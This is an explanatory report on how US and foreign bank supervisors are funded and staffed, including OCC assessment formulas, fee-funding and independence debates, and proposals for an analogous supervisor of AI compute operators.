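# Funding, staffing and technical expertise of supervisory examiners, from banks to AI compute operators

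## Bank examination and the idea of a compute supervisor

A supervisory examiner works for a public authority and visits the firms it oversees to inspect their records, systems and management. In the United States, the work is most familiar from banking. Congress created the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) in 1863 to charter and oversee national banks, and examiners at the OCC and its sister agencies read loan files, test controls, question managers and require banks to fix the problems they find. Since 2023, researchers have proposed comparable oversight of compute operators, the companies that run large data centers of AI chips for themselves or for customers. A compute supervisor, a public body that licensed and examined these companies, would have to find money to pay examiners and people able to do the work. Bank supervisors have long experience with both problems.

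### Supervision and regulation

Bank regulation sets general rules that banks must follow, while supervision is an authority's continuing oversight of individual banks. The main tool of supervision is the examination, a structured inspection by the authority's own staff. The Federal Reserve's *About Bank Supervision* explains that both are needed because no set of rules can anticipate every risk a bank might take or every way of mismanaging it. Examiners therefore judge both whether a bank obeys the rules and how well it handles its risks. The Federal Reserve compares them to referees, since they watch banks but do not run them. Examiners have broader discretion than referees, however, because they may object to a lawful practice that looks dangerous, while a referee penalizes only breaches of the rules.

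The economists Thomas Eisenbach, David Lucca and Robert Townsend distinguish bank regulation from supervision by the kind of information each uses. In *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, they assume that regulators can act only on "hard" information, such as a bank's capital or its lines of business. Supervisors can also use "soft" information, such as whether the bank's risk managers are competent and whether its executives sideline them in important decisions. In their model, the rules are set first. The bank then chooses a safe or a risky course, and supervisors monitor it and receive a signal about which course it chose. The signal can be wrong in either direction. Supervisors intervene based on this signal before anyone knows how the bank's choice will turn out.

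In this model, monitoring makes the signal more reliable and also leads banks that expect scrutiny to take less risk to begin with. The model also implies that a prudent bank with alert supervisors can still fail through bad luck, so a single failure is almost no evidence of whether the supervisors missed something. Judging examiners by results therefore requires comparing many banks.

### Who examines which banks

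A bank's charter, the licence under which it operates, determines its main supervisor. The OCC examines national banks, federal savings associations, and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks. According to the OCC's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* for fiscal year 2027, it supervised 961 national banks and savings associations and 49 foreign branches and agencies at the end of September 2025, which together held about $16.7 trillion in assets.

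A state-chartered bank answers to both its state's banking agency and a federal supervisor. The Federal Reserve supervises state banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System and, as the San Francisco Fed explains, also oversees the holding companies that own banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, supervises the other state banks. By its own count, the FDIC supervised 2,738 of the country's 4,336 insured institutions at the end of 2025, more than any other federal supervisor. The OCC supervises far fewer banks, but they hold most of the industry's assets.

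These jurisdictions overlap. A large banking group can have OCC examiners in its national bank and Federal Reserve examiners at the parent company, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has authority over consumer finance law at banks with more than $10 billion in assets. Federal law requires the agencies to coordinate their examinations where practical and to use one another's reports. The agencies' joint council, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), recommends common standards and runs schools for examiners.

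### One examination, from request letter to correction

Statute and regulation require a full on-site examination of every national bank every 12 to 18 months (OCC, 2025). The longer interval is for smaller banks in good condition. Congress recently raised the size limit for it from $3 billion to $6 billion in assets, and the agencies wrote the change into their rules in September 2026 (OCC, *Agencies Reduce Regulatory Burden for Community Banks*, 2026). Between examinations, the agencies monitor these banks remotely.

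The OCC's *Bank Supervision Process* (2018), part of its handbook for examiners, describes the steps of an examination in detail. Well before the team arrives, the examiner in charge writes a strategy for the bank, with objectives, a work plan and an estimate of the working days and level of experience needed. Examiners then discuss the scope with the bank's managers and send a request letter for documents. They study the documents they receive, and the examiner in charge divides the work among the team. At an entrance meeting, the examiner in charge tells management what the team will look at and who will do what.

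On site, the team works through a standard set of questions, called the core assessment, and adds expanded procedures where the bank's risks call for them. If examiners still have doubts about the bank's audits, internal controls or risk management, they consider a third, more thorough layer called verification. Even in low-risk areas, they periodically test transactions to see whether important controls work. For example, if a bank limits its lending to any one industry, an examiner would read the policy, then check a sample of loans to see whether the bank had kept to the limit.

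Examiners share preliminary findings with the bank's managers during the examination, and the managers can supply missing information or dispute the findings. Before the exit meeting, the examiner in charge reviews significant findings and proposed ratings with superiors at the OCC, so that the conclusions do not rest on one person's view. At the meeting, the examiner in charge presents the findings and asks management to commit to correcting the deficiencies. The bank's board of directors later receives a written report and meets the examiner in charge to discuss it. Examination is closer to continuous at large banks, where examiners carry out a series of targeted reviews, send a letter after each, and summarize the year's work in the report.

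Examiners score a bank from 1 (strongest) to 5 (weakest) on six components, known by their initials as CAMELS: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They also give the bank a composite rating on the same scale. The law firm Manatt explains in *FFIEC Proposes Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* that the composite is confidential but affects how often examiners return, how quickly the agency handles the bank's applications and whether it takes enforcement action.

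In September 2025, 93 percent of the OCC's banks had a composite rating of 1 or 2. On December 4, 2026, the FFIEC (2026) completed the first comprehensive revision of the CAMELS rating system in 30 years. The revision keeps the six components but ties the scores more closely to matters that materially affect a bank's finances. Each agency must still adopt it. The OCC's examiners will use the old version until their agency adopts the new one, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

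The usual tool for requiring a correction is a "matter requiring attention", or MRA. Under the OCC's handbook, examiners describe the deficient practice, its cause if they can identify it, what could happen if it continues, what the bank must do, and what the bank has committed to do. The bank draws up a plan with dates and responsible staff. Before closing the matter, examiners verify that the bank did what it promised and validate that the remedy works and lasts, so every finding adds to their future workload. If the bank fails to correct the problem, the OCC can take enforcement action, informally at first if the bank is otherwise sound, or formally if the deficiencies are severe or keep recurring.

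In 2026 the OCC and the FDIC narrowed the grounds for issuing a matter requiring attention (MRA). The handbook's older standard let examiners issue one for a departure from sound governance, internal control or risk management. Under the new rule, set out in the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the practice must be imprudent and must also either have caused material financial harm to the bank or be reasonably expected to cause such harm or a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Examiners can also issue an MRA for an actual violation of a banking or banking-related law or regulation. For lesser weaknesses they can offer a "supervisory observation", which leaves the bank free to decide what to do. The rule took effect on November 2, according to the law firm Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention*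 (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

A compute supervisor could not simply copy the bank standard, which is based on harm to the institution's finances. That standard would miss the most important case, in which a customer uses rented chips in a way that endangers the public but costs the operator nothing.

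### The proposed compute supervisor

A compute supervisor would examine an operator's accelerator clusters, scheduler records and customer screening. Accelerator clusters are large groups of AI chips networked to work on one task, and developers use them to train the most capable AI models. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes data centers that house tens of thousands of these chips. The scheduler is the software that decides which job runs on which machines and when, so its records show what ran on the clusters. Customer screening means checking who a customer is, who owns it and whether the operator may lawfully serve it.

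Screening was the first of these to attract a detailed proposal, which was modeled on banking. Rules against money laundering have long required banks to "know their customers", and OCC examiners check whether they do. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapted the idea to companies that sell computing power above a set threshold. They would keep records and verify each customer and its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The government could also define high-risk profiles and require the companies to report customers who fit them.

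The idea had backers outside academia. Semafor reported in 2023 that the White House was considering requiring cloud companies to disclose their AI customers, and that OpenAI and the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had been advocating similar rules. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 adopted part of the idea, calling for identity checks on foreign cloud customers and reports when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

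Heim and colleagues propose that operators secure the AI systems they host, keep records of use, verify what customers are doing, and cut off customers who break the rules. To check the operators themselves, the proposal also suggests licensing and spot checks, which comes close to bank supervision. It would include companies that run chips for their own use, so that an AI developer could not avoid the rules by acting as its own supplier.

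Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), proposes that companies report large data centers and large foreign cloud jobs to the government, but the authorization he describes is for developers who train risky models. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers how a developer could evade any such scheme by spreading one training run over many smaller sites, and proposes registering every cluster above a threshold of computing speed or chip memory.

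A supervisor would also have to decide which facilities to cover. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues for tracking AI chips instead of buildings. There are hundreds or thousands of medium and large data centers, some of which run secret government networks. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2024 that more than 80 percent of the industry's electricity went to work other than AI. That share has probably shifted since then, but a supervisor that licensed every data center would still spend much of its examiners' time in places with no AI chips.

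No government appears to have had a compute supervisor of this kind by December 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that international proposals were still at the stage of concepts or early negotiation, and that they depended on technical tools, such as reliable on-chip metering, that were not yet good enough.

Singapore has come closest to a licensing regime. *Singapore Proposes New Licensing Framework for Data Centers* (Oladimeji, 2026) describes a draft bill under which data centers above 10 megawatts that serve outside customers would need a licence from the Infocomm Media Development Authority. Large cloud companies would also need a licence, and a separate framework would cover data centers between 3 and 9 megawatts. Breaches could bring fines of up to S$1 million or 10 percent of annual turnover in Singapore, according to w.media's *Singapore’s Digital Infrastructure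 Bill introduces S$1 million fine under new licensing regime* (2026). However, the bill is meant to keep services running through power failures, fires and similar disruptions, as w.media's *Singapore’s Digital Infrastructure Bill introduces licensing requirements* explains. Inspectors under such a law would check systems such as cooling and would have no obvious reason to examine what customers were training. In the United States, Capacity reported on a draft export rule under which foreign buyers of large numbers of Nvidia chips might have to accept visits by US officials, but these visits would be a condition of sale rather than continuing supervision.

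An examination workforce needs funding, enough staff, competence and independence, whether it examines banks or AI compute operators. The OCC receives no appropriation from Congress and gets about 94 percent of its funding from charges on the banks it examines. Staff size limits how many files a team can open and how soon it can return to see whether a correction has lasted. Competence matters because an examiner who cannot read a scheduler's records has to take the operator's word for what they contain. Independence is the hardest of the four for an outsider to check, because the ratings are confidential and examiners reach them after long private dealings with the managers they are judging.

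## How fees on banks pay for their supervision

The OCC funds most of its work through assessments, compulsory charges that it collects from banks twice a year. Most of the rest comes from interest on Treasury securities. The OCC notes in its report to Congress that the Comptroller of the Currency, who heads the agency, has the legal power to set the charges and decide how to spend the proceeds.

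Other bank supervisors get their money from different sources. The FDIC draws on its deposit insurance fund and the Federal Reserve on its own earnings, while the European Central Bank divides its costs among banks each year. The source matters to American banks because they can choose between a national and a state charter, and a national bank pays for more of its own supervision than a state bank does.

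### How the OCC calculates the charge

The OCC bases each bank's fee mainly on its total assets. It takes the figures for December 31 and June 30 from the call report, a financial statement that every bank files quarterly. It withdraws the fee from the bank's account on March 31 and September 30, after at least seven business days' notice. The March payment covers January to June, and the September payment covers July to December.

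The OCC sorts banks into eleven brackets by size. Under the formula in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), a bank pays a base amount for its assets up to the bottom of its bracket, plus a marginal rate on the rest:

half-yearly assessment = base amount + marginal rate × (total assets − bottom of bracket)

The OCC's fees work like income tax brackets, except that the rates fall as a bank's assets rise. *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency Fees and Assessments* (2025) lists the rates for 2026. A bank pays $82.45 per million dollars on its assets between $2 million and $20 million, $39.57 per million on those between $1 billion and $2 billion, and $27.45 per million on those above $250 billion. The table applies the schedule to banks of five sizes.

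| Total assets | Half-yearly assessment, 2026 | Assessment per $1 million of assets |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $8,846 | $88.46 |
| $1 billion | $46,020 | $46.02 |
| $10 billion | $346,003 | $34.60 |
| $250 billion | $7,031,393 | $28.13 |
| $1 trillion | $27,616,643 | $27.62 |

Fees per dollar of assets fall as banks get larger, mostly among small banks. A $1 billion bank pays about half the rate of a $100 million bank, while a $1 trillion bank pays almost the same rate as a $250 billion bank. Falling rates make sense if part of an examination takes about as long at a small bank as at a larger one. Examiners have to read the board's minutes and the audit reports at both.

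If one company owns several national banks, the OCC charges the largest the full general assessment and each of the others, which it calls "non-lead" banks, 12 percent less. A non-lead bank with $10 billion in assets would therefore pay about $304,500 per half-year in 2026 instead of $346,003.

Other banks pay extra because their balance sheets understate the work they create for examiners. An independent trust bank manages clients' money, which does not appear among its own assets, so the OCC charges it a second fee based on the assets it manages. For example, a trust bank with $50 million on its balance sheet and $10 billion under management would pay a general assessment of about $5,500 and a trust fee of about $44,600. Independent credit card banks pay a similar second fee based on card debts they have moved off their balance sheets. The OCC also charges for special examinations and investigations,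 at $137 an hour in 2026 and $131 in 2027.

The last adjustment, the condition surcharge, raises fees for banks in poor condition. A bank with a composite CAMELS rating of 3 pays 50 percent more, and a bank rated 4 or 5 pays 100 percent more. The OCC argued in 1997, and repeated in the Federal Register (2026), that weak banks need more of its examiners' time. Without a surcharge, healthy banks would in effect subsidize their weaker competitors.

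The OCC calculates its surcharge on troubled banks only on the part of the assessment that comes from the first $250 billion of a bank's assets. It raised this limit in January 2025, so the largest troubled banks now pay more than before, though still less than if the surcharge applied to their whole assessment.

### One bank's bill

Consider a hypothetical national bank with $10 billion in assets, a composite rating of 2 and no sister banks. It falls in the bracket from $6 billion to $20 billion, for which the 2026 base amount is $226,287 and the marginal rate is 0.000029929. The bank's assets exceed the bottom of the bracket by $4 billion, so its half-yearly assessment is:

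$226,287 + 0.000029929 × $4,000,000,000 = $226,287 + $119,716 = $346,003

If examiners downgraded the bank to a 3 in February 2026, the March bill would stay the same, because the OCC uses the rating the bank held on December 31. The September bill would rise by half, to about $519,000. If the rating fell to 4 instead, the September bill would double, to about $692,000.

The OCC is cutting the rates in its schedule by 25 percent for 2027. The 2027 amounts in the table below are the 2026 amounts less 25 percent, assuming that the bank's assets stay the same.

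| Composite rating | Half-yearly bill, 2026 | Half-yearly bill, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | $346,003 | $259,502 |
| 3 | $519,005 | $389,253 |
| 4 or 5 | $692,006 | $519,005 |

After the cut, a bank rated 4 pays what a bank rated 3 paid the year before. Neither sum is large for a bank of this size. At a 1 percent return on assets, it would earn $100 million a year, and a downgrade from 2 to 3 would add about $350,000 to its annual assessments at 2026 rates. The surcharge can help cover the cost of closer supervision, but it probably gives managers little additional reason to avoid a downgrade.

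The effect is even weaker at the largest banks because of the $250 billion limit. A bank with $1 trillion in assets pays about $27.6 million per half-year in 2026. A rating of 3 would add $3.5 million, or 13 percent, and a rating of 4 would add $7.0 million, or 25 percent. That $7.0 million is the highest surcharge any bank could pay on its general assessment.

### The OCC's surplus and its rate cuts

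In the fiscal year ending September 30, 2025, the OCC collected $1.203 billion in assessments, $47 million in interest and $17 million in other income. It committed $1.302 billion to spending, 89 percent of it for supervision. Fees on banks also paid for writing rules ($124 million) and granting charters ($23 million). Salaries and benefits made up about three-quarters of all spending. The agency cost $7.14 for every $100,000 in assets held by the banks it oversaw.

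The OCC spent about $35 million more than it took in that year and covered the difference from savings. It could easily afford to, since its net position (assets minus debts) was $1.767 billion at the end of the year. That equaled 1.4 years of spending at the 2025 level, or almost 1.5 years at the lower level it expected for 2026.

An agency without an appropriation has good reason to keep a reserve. Its income would fall if a few large banks merged or changed charters, and its workload would rise in a banking crisis, when banks are least able to pay more. But the OCC has concluded that it holds too much, and it has changed its rates three times in two years:

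- In January 2025, it raised its marginal rates by 16 percent on assets above $40 billion and by 2.65 percent, to match inflation, on assets below that (OCC (2024)).
- In September 2025, it cut them by 30 percent on assets up to $40 billion and by 22 percent above that, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *OCC reduces semiannual assessment rates* (2025). This was its fifth decrease since 2017.
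- In January 2027, after holding rates steady for 2026, it will cut them by another 25 percent.

Together, these changes cut the rate on a bank's first $40 billion of assets by about 46 percent from its 2024 level, and the rate on assets above that by about 32 percent, so small and medium-sized banks have gained the most in percentage terms.

The OCC gave efficiency as its main reason for both fee cuts. When Comptroller Jonathan Gould announced the 2025 cut, he said the agency was modernizing supervision, using technology, concentrating on material financial risks, and passing the savings on to banks (OCC, 2025). The December 2026 announcement, reprinted in Crowdfund Insider's *OCC Reduces Assessment Rates For National Banks And Federal Savings Associations* (2026), again cites efficiency and adds that the cut will slow the growth of a surplus that had far outpaced the agency's needs. The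 OCC's *Calendar Year 2027 Fees and Assessments Structure* adds that the cut is meant to encourage new entrants to the federal banking system. Much of the saving comes from employing fewer people. The agency expected its staff to fall by a fifth between fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026.

The OCC's earlier budget estimates suggest that the latest cut to assessments will shrink the agency's unspent balance. The agency had expected assessments to stay at $1.089 billion in fiscal 2027 and the balance to rise by about $18 million. A 25 percent cut would remove about $272 million in income, so the balance would fall by about $254 million. The agency could run a deficit of that size for more than six years before the balance ran out. However, it had not yet approved a 2027 budget when it made the estimates, and it may since have spent less or collected more than it expected.

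### Extending the charges to stablecoin issuers

The OCC will soon apply its fee system to a new kind of firm, the issuer of payment stablecoins. A payment stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount of money, usually one dollar, and backs with a reserve of safe assets. The GENIUS Act of 2025 made the OCC the supervisor of many of these issuers, including some that are not banks. The agency's final rule, published in October 2026, takes effect on January 18, 2027, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026).

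The OCC chose to adapt its existing fee rather than design a new one. Under the proposed version of the rule, published in the Federal Register in March 2026, issuers would have the same size brackets and rates as banks. The OCC would apply the formula separately to an issuer's ordinary assets and to the reserve it must hold, take 35 percent off the result for the reserve, and add the two amounts together. The proposal let the agency raise this discount to as much as 55 percent as it learned what supervising issuers costs.

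The OCC has kept the 35 percent discount for 2027. At the reduced 2027 rates, an issuer with $10 billion in reserves and $100 million in other assets would pay about $168,700 per half-year on its reserves and $6,600 on its other assets. A bank with the same total assets would pay about $262,000 per half-year. The discount seems reasonable, since the law restricts reserves to cash, short-term Treasury securities and similar holdings, which examiners can check more easily than business loans.

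The proposal also dealt with the ways in which an issuer differs from a bank:

- **Reports.** Many issuers do not file call reports, so the OCC would require a quarterly report of their assets and calculate the charge from that.
- **Missing reserves.** If an issuer held less than the law requires, the OCC would charge it as though it held the full amount. An issuer could not lower its bill by letting its reserves run short.
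- **Custody.** An issuer that earned at least half its income from safekeeping assets for others would pay a further fee, modeled on the one for independent trust banks.
- **Special work.** The OCC would bill issuers for special examinations and investigations. This could include some state-supervised issuers that pay it no regular assessment.

Issuers in poor condition will pay a surcharge, as banks do. It is 50 percent for an issuer in less than satisfactory condition and 100 percent for one that the OCC finds deficient or critically deficient. The OCC will first collect from issuers on September 30, 2027, more than eight months after the rule takes effect. It can wait because it already has a staff and a large reserve. A new agency, such as a compute supervisor, would have neither and would need another source of money until its first fees arrived.

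### Why a state charter costs less

The FDIC pays for supervision from the Deposit Insurance Fund, which exists mainly to repay depositors when a bank fails. All insured banks, national and state, pay quarterly premiums into the fund. The FDIC bases each bank's premium on its assets minus its tangible equity, and riskier banks pay higher rates. For most small banks, the rate depends partly on CAMELS ratings, so a downgrade can raise a bank's premium as well as any surcharge it owes the OCC. The FDIC does not charge the state banks it supervises a separate fee for regular examinations.

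The Federal Reserve pays for supervision out of its general income, most of which is interest on the securities it owns. It normally sends what is left after expenses to the Treasury, so taxpayers bear the cost indirectly. This arrangement makes its supervisors' budget unusually secure. Starting in 2022, the Federal Reserve paid out more in interest than it earned, but it kept operating and recorded the losses as an amount to recover from future profits.

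The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the Federal Reserve to charge large bank holding companies for the cost of supervising them, and a 2018 law set the threshold at $100 billion in assets. Each company pays a flat $50,000 plus an amount in proportion to its assets. The Federal Reserve passes this money on to the Treasury and does not use it to pay examiners, so the charge reimburses the public without making the supervisor depend on the firms for funding.

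State banking departments rely mostly on assessments and examination fees, though in many states the legislature must still approve their budgets. Their charges vary widely and can change quickly. Oklahoma's banking board approved its largest assessment reduction ever for 2026, according to the Oklahoma Bankers Association's notice *State Banking Board reduces assessment; OCC’s holds steady* (2025). The board cut the standard rate by 75 percent for banks with less than $1 billion in assets, 40 percent for those between $1 billion and $2 billion, and 30 percent for larger ones. The state's bank commissioner said the standard rate already falls as banks grow, so the different discounts should give all banks a similar overall reduction.

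State banks have both a state and a federal supervisor but pay directly only for the state's work, whereas national banks pay the OCC for all of its work. FDIC economists Christine Blair and Rose Kushmeider examined this arrangement in *Challenges to the Dual Banking System* (2006).

A national bank with $1 billion in assets pays the OCC about $92,000 for 2026. Suppose a state bank of the same size needs the same amount of supervision, and the state and the FDIC each do half of it. State and federal examiners often split the work by taking turns examining healthy small banks. If the state charged exactly what its half cost, the bank would pay about $46,000. The OCC's 2027 cut would lower the national bank's bill to about $69,000, which is still more than the state bank would pay.

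National banks can reasonably complain that their insurance premiums help pay for the supervision of their state-chartered competitors. But the FDIC would need to watch the banks it insures even if it were not their main supervisor, and all insured banks benefit when it prevents a costly failure. The complaint also does not apply to state banks that the Federal Reserve supervises, because the Treasury bears that cost.

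The price difference gives banks some reason to prefer a state charter, and the OCC's rules make it fairly cheap to leave. A bank that gives up its national charter by December 31 owes nothing for the following half-year. If it leaves between then and March 31, the OCC refunds half of the assessment for the period. After March 31, the OCC keeps the full amount. An agency funded by fees therefore loses income soon after a bank leaves, which is one reason to ask whether such funding affects its judgment.

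### Who pays in other countries

The European Central Bank (ECB) has supervised the largest banks in the euro area since 2014 and recovers the cost through an annual fee. Since 2020, it has waited until the end of the year, added up what it actually spent on supervision, and divided that sum among the banks. The OCC instead uses a schedule of rates, which brings in more money whenever banks grow, whether or not supervision costs more, so a surplus can build up. The ECB's method largely prevents a surplus, but banks do not know their exact bills in advance.

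The ECB splits its costs between the large banks it supervises directly and the smaller ones that national authorities supervise under its oversight. Within each group, banks share 10 percent of the cost equally. They share the other 90 percent based on their total assets and total risk exposure, weighted equally. Total risk exposure counts risky assets more heavily than safe ones.

In an invented example, 100 large banks have to cover €600 million. Each pays €0.6 million as its equal share of the first 10 percent. A bank with 2 percent of the group's assets and 3 percent of its risk exposure also pays 2.5 percent of the remaining €540 million, or €13.5 million, for a total of €14.1 million. A safer bank with the same assets would pay less. The OCC doesn't adjust its fees for risk until a bank's rating falls to 3. National authorities in the euro area can also charge their own fees, so a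 bank may pay two supervisors.

*Financial Governance of Banking Supervision* (Masciandaro, Nieto and Prast, 2007) provides the broadest comparison of funding methods. It sorts the main bank supervisors in 90 countries and territories by who paid for them. Public money could come from the government's budget or from seigniorage, the profit a central bank makes by issuing money.

| Type of supervisor | Wholly public funding | Mixed funding | Wholly funded by supervised firms |
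|---|---|---|---|
| Central banks (53) | 48 | 3 | 2 |
| Separate authorities (37) | 8 | 6 | 23 |

Central banks rarely charged for supervision, while most separate authorities were funded entirely by fees. This is probably because a central bank already has income to pay examiners, and a separate agency has to find it. Hong Kong and Slovenia were the exceptions among central banks. Hong Kong charged an annual licence fee, plus an amount for each branch. Slovenia charged banks according to their risk-weighted assets, and when examiners found irregularities, it added a penalty based on the hours they had spent at the bank.

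Masciandaro and colleagues then tested statistically which features of a country went with public funding. Having a central bank as supervisor was the strongest predictor. Public funding was also more common outside Europe and in countries where companies relied more on banks than on securities markets for finance. The size of the economy, its level of development, the quality of government and the legal tradition made no clear difference.

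The researchers had also expected countries with a few dominant banks to prefer public funding, because large banks might more easily influence a supervisor they paid for. In a smaller sample of 76 countries, they found weak evidence of the opposite.

The study describes how governments fund supervisors but does not test which method produces better supervision. It is nearly 20 years old, and several European countries have since reorganized their supervisors. It also counts only one main supervisor per country, so it lists the American supervisor as a central bank with wholly public funding. That describes the Federal Reserve but leaves out the OCC, whose banks hold most of the American banking industry's assets and pay for their own supervision.

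## Whether funding by the supervised weakens independence

A national bank that switches to a state charter stops paying the OCC. Critics of fee funding argue that this prospect gives the agency a reason to go easy on banks, especially the biggest. The argument has four steps:

1. The supervisor's budget comes from the firms it supervises.
2. A firm can withdraw its payment or shrink it.
3. The people who decide the findings feel the loss.
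4. They therefore soften the findings.

The Congressional Research Service (2019) reports that critics have raised the same concern outside banking, as agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration have come to rely more on user fees. The OECD found that half of the regulators it surveyed are funded entirely by fees, and it does not consider any funding source right or wrong in all cases. Showing that firms pay for their own supervision is therefore easy but proves little about independence. The harder questions are whether firms can stop paying, who would notice if they did, and whether anyone behaves differently as a result.

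### Whether a bank can stop paying

A supervisory fee differs from a price because no national bank can refuse to pay the OCC's bill and keep its charter. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, notes that agencies cannot always withhold a service until they are paid, so they need other ways to collect. The OCC collects by debiting the bank's account.

A bank can, however, change its charter, so the OCC's fee is compulsory only while the bank remains a national bank. The European Central Bank's fee is much closer to a compulsory levy, because a large euro-area bank would have to shrink, restructure or move its business to escape it. Premiums for American deposit insurance are also hard to avoid, since a bank owes them whether its charter is national or state.

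Some large banks have changed supervisors by switching charters. JPMorgan Chase and its predecessor moved their lead bank from a national to a state charter and back between 1996 and 2010. Most banks, however, don't switch. Of the 649 savings banks that came under the OCC in 2011, 39 moved to another supervisor within a year and another 49 over the next few years, about 14 percent in all.

Banks that switch regulators may have good reasons. *Switching primary federal regulators* (Rosen, 2005) found that banks generally earned higher returns after switching, with little significant change in risk. They tended to hold less equity relative to their assets, but broader measures of risk, such as the failure rate, showed no increase. Rosen considered this consistent with beneficial competition between regulators, though the results differed between periods.

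Congress has also made it harder for a troubled bank to switch supervisors. Since 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act has generally barred a bank from changing charters while it is under a formal enforcement order, or a memorandum of understanding about a significant supervisory problem, unless its current supervisor raises no objection. A bank can still switch after examiners have begun to criticize it but before the agency has acted formally. If the threat of departure influences supervisors at all, it probably does so during that period.

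A firm that can leave its supervisor has bargaining power over it, which can weaken the supervisor even when no fees are at stake. Before 2008, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised the largest investment banks under a voluntary program. Congress, not the banks, set the SEC's budget. *A Regulator's Career Option* (2026) recounts that the program was meant to fill a gap in the law, and that the SEC concluded after the crisis that voluntary regulation had not worked.

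### Who would feel the loss

The revenue the OCC would lose if a bank left depends on the bank's size. At 2026 rates, a national bank with $10 billion in assets pays about $692,000 a year, or 0.06 percent of the $1.089 billion in assessments that the OCC expected for the year. Losing that bank would barely affect the agency's budget. A bank with $1 trillion in assets pays about $55 million, or 5 percent. Its departure would hurt the budget, although the OCC's large reserve could cover the gap for years.

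Examiners have less at stake than the agency's leaders, because a salaried examiner loses nothing directly when one bank leaves, whereas the Comptroller has to plan a budget and defend the national charter. Examiners clear significant conclusions with their superiors before the exit meeting, and the leadership decides whether to take enforcement action. Pressure from fees would therefore be more likely to delay action by the leadership than to keep examiners from seeing problems on site.

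The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has published a proposal based on nearly the opposite concern, that examiners have too little personal stake in how their banks perform. Examiners would receive part of their pay as bonuses tied to the value of the bank's debt and equity, and a separate bonus tied to the timing of a decision to take over a failing bank. If weak personal incentives explain supervisors' mistakes, funding supervision through taxes instead of fees would not prevent them.

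### State and federal examiners at the same bank

Comparing lenient and strict supervisors is difficult because banks choose their charters. A bank that plans to take risks might seek out a lenient supervisor, so its later troubles would reflect its own plans as much as the supervisor's leniency. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, avoided this problem by using a rotation of examiners. Under rules that followed a 1994 law, state and federal examiners alternated at many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The rotation determined which examiner came next, regardless of the bank's condition.

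The state might examine a bank in 2000, the FDIC in 2001 and the state again in 2002. Over many banks and years, each agency should examine about the same mix of healthy and unhealthy banks, so a lasting difference in ratings must come from the examiners or their agencies. The study covered 1996 to 2010 and included only banks with a composite rating of 1 or 2 at their last examination, because weaker banks left the rotation.

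Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. The gap appeared in all six components of the rating and was widest for management, where examiners rely most on judgment. State examiners then partly offset this by upgrading banks more often. Under federal examiners, banks also reported more bad loans, higher capital and lower profits. Banks began making some of these changes before the federal examiners arrived, so the difference in strictness was probably larger than the difference in ratings.

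Agarwal and colleagues found it unlikely that the states' leniency reflected a sensible division of labor, with a gentler state visit followed by a thorough federal one. State examiners kept reversing federal examiners' conclusions, which they would not do if their visits were only preliminary. They were also most lenient when the local economy was weak, which is when banks most need a thorough examination. States whose examiners were more lenient than their federal counterparts had higher rates of bank failure, and the assets of their failed banks sold at deeper discounts.

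These results are consistent with the fee argument, since state departments rely mainly on charges to banks, while the federal examiners in the rotation came from the FDIC and the Federal Reserve, neither of which bills state banks for routine examinations. They don't isolate the effect of fees, however, because state and federal agencies differ in much more than funding. Agarwal and colleagues looked for the causes of state leniency and found that local unemployment had the largest effect. State supervisors seemed reluctant to crack down on banks when local people were losing jobs. Shortages of money and skilled staff also mattered, though the problem there was the amount of money a department had rather than its source. The researchers found no support for corruption as a cause, including favors in return for later jobs at banks.

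A defender of the fee argument could reply that a state department worries most about its income in a slump, when failures and mergers reduce the number of banks paying fees. The rotation between state and federal examiners cannot test this reply, because each switch changes both the examiners' funding and their local loyalties. The rotation also excludes the OCC, since national banks have no state examiners. It does offer some support for the claim that banks respond to leniency, because their decisions to enter or relocate to a state were related to the gap in leniency between its examiners and the federal ones.

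There is still no settled estimate of how much fees alone soften supervision. Isolating their effect would require a change in what a bank pays while its supervisor, condition and location stay the same. *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2014) studies the effect of funding directly, using evidence from banking, but it has remained a working paper, and in August 2025 Manela listed it on his website under "Not so working papers".

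### The Office of Thrift Supervision

Critics of fee funding most often cite the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which oversaw savings banks, or thrifts, from 1989 to 2011. Like the OCC, it was funded by assessments, but it had fewer large banks to collect them from. The largest was Washington Mutual, a $300 billion thrift whose collapse in September 2008 was the biggest bank failure in American history. A Senate investigation reported in 2011 that Washington Mutual had supplied 12 to 15 percent of the agency's revenue. In one email, OTS director John Reich called the thrift's chief executive his largest constituent in terms of assessments.

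The Senate investigation found that OTS examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual over five years. The agency nevertheless kept the thrift's composite rating at 2 until February 2008, and even then used only informal measures: a board resolution in March and a memorandum of understanding in September, the month the thrift failed. The examiners saw the problems, but their superiors did not force a correction. This pattern may be common. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) found that supervisors anticipate most bank failures with high accuracy.

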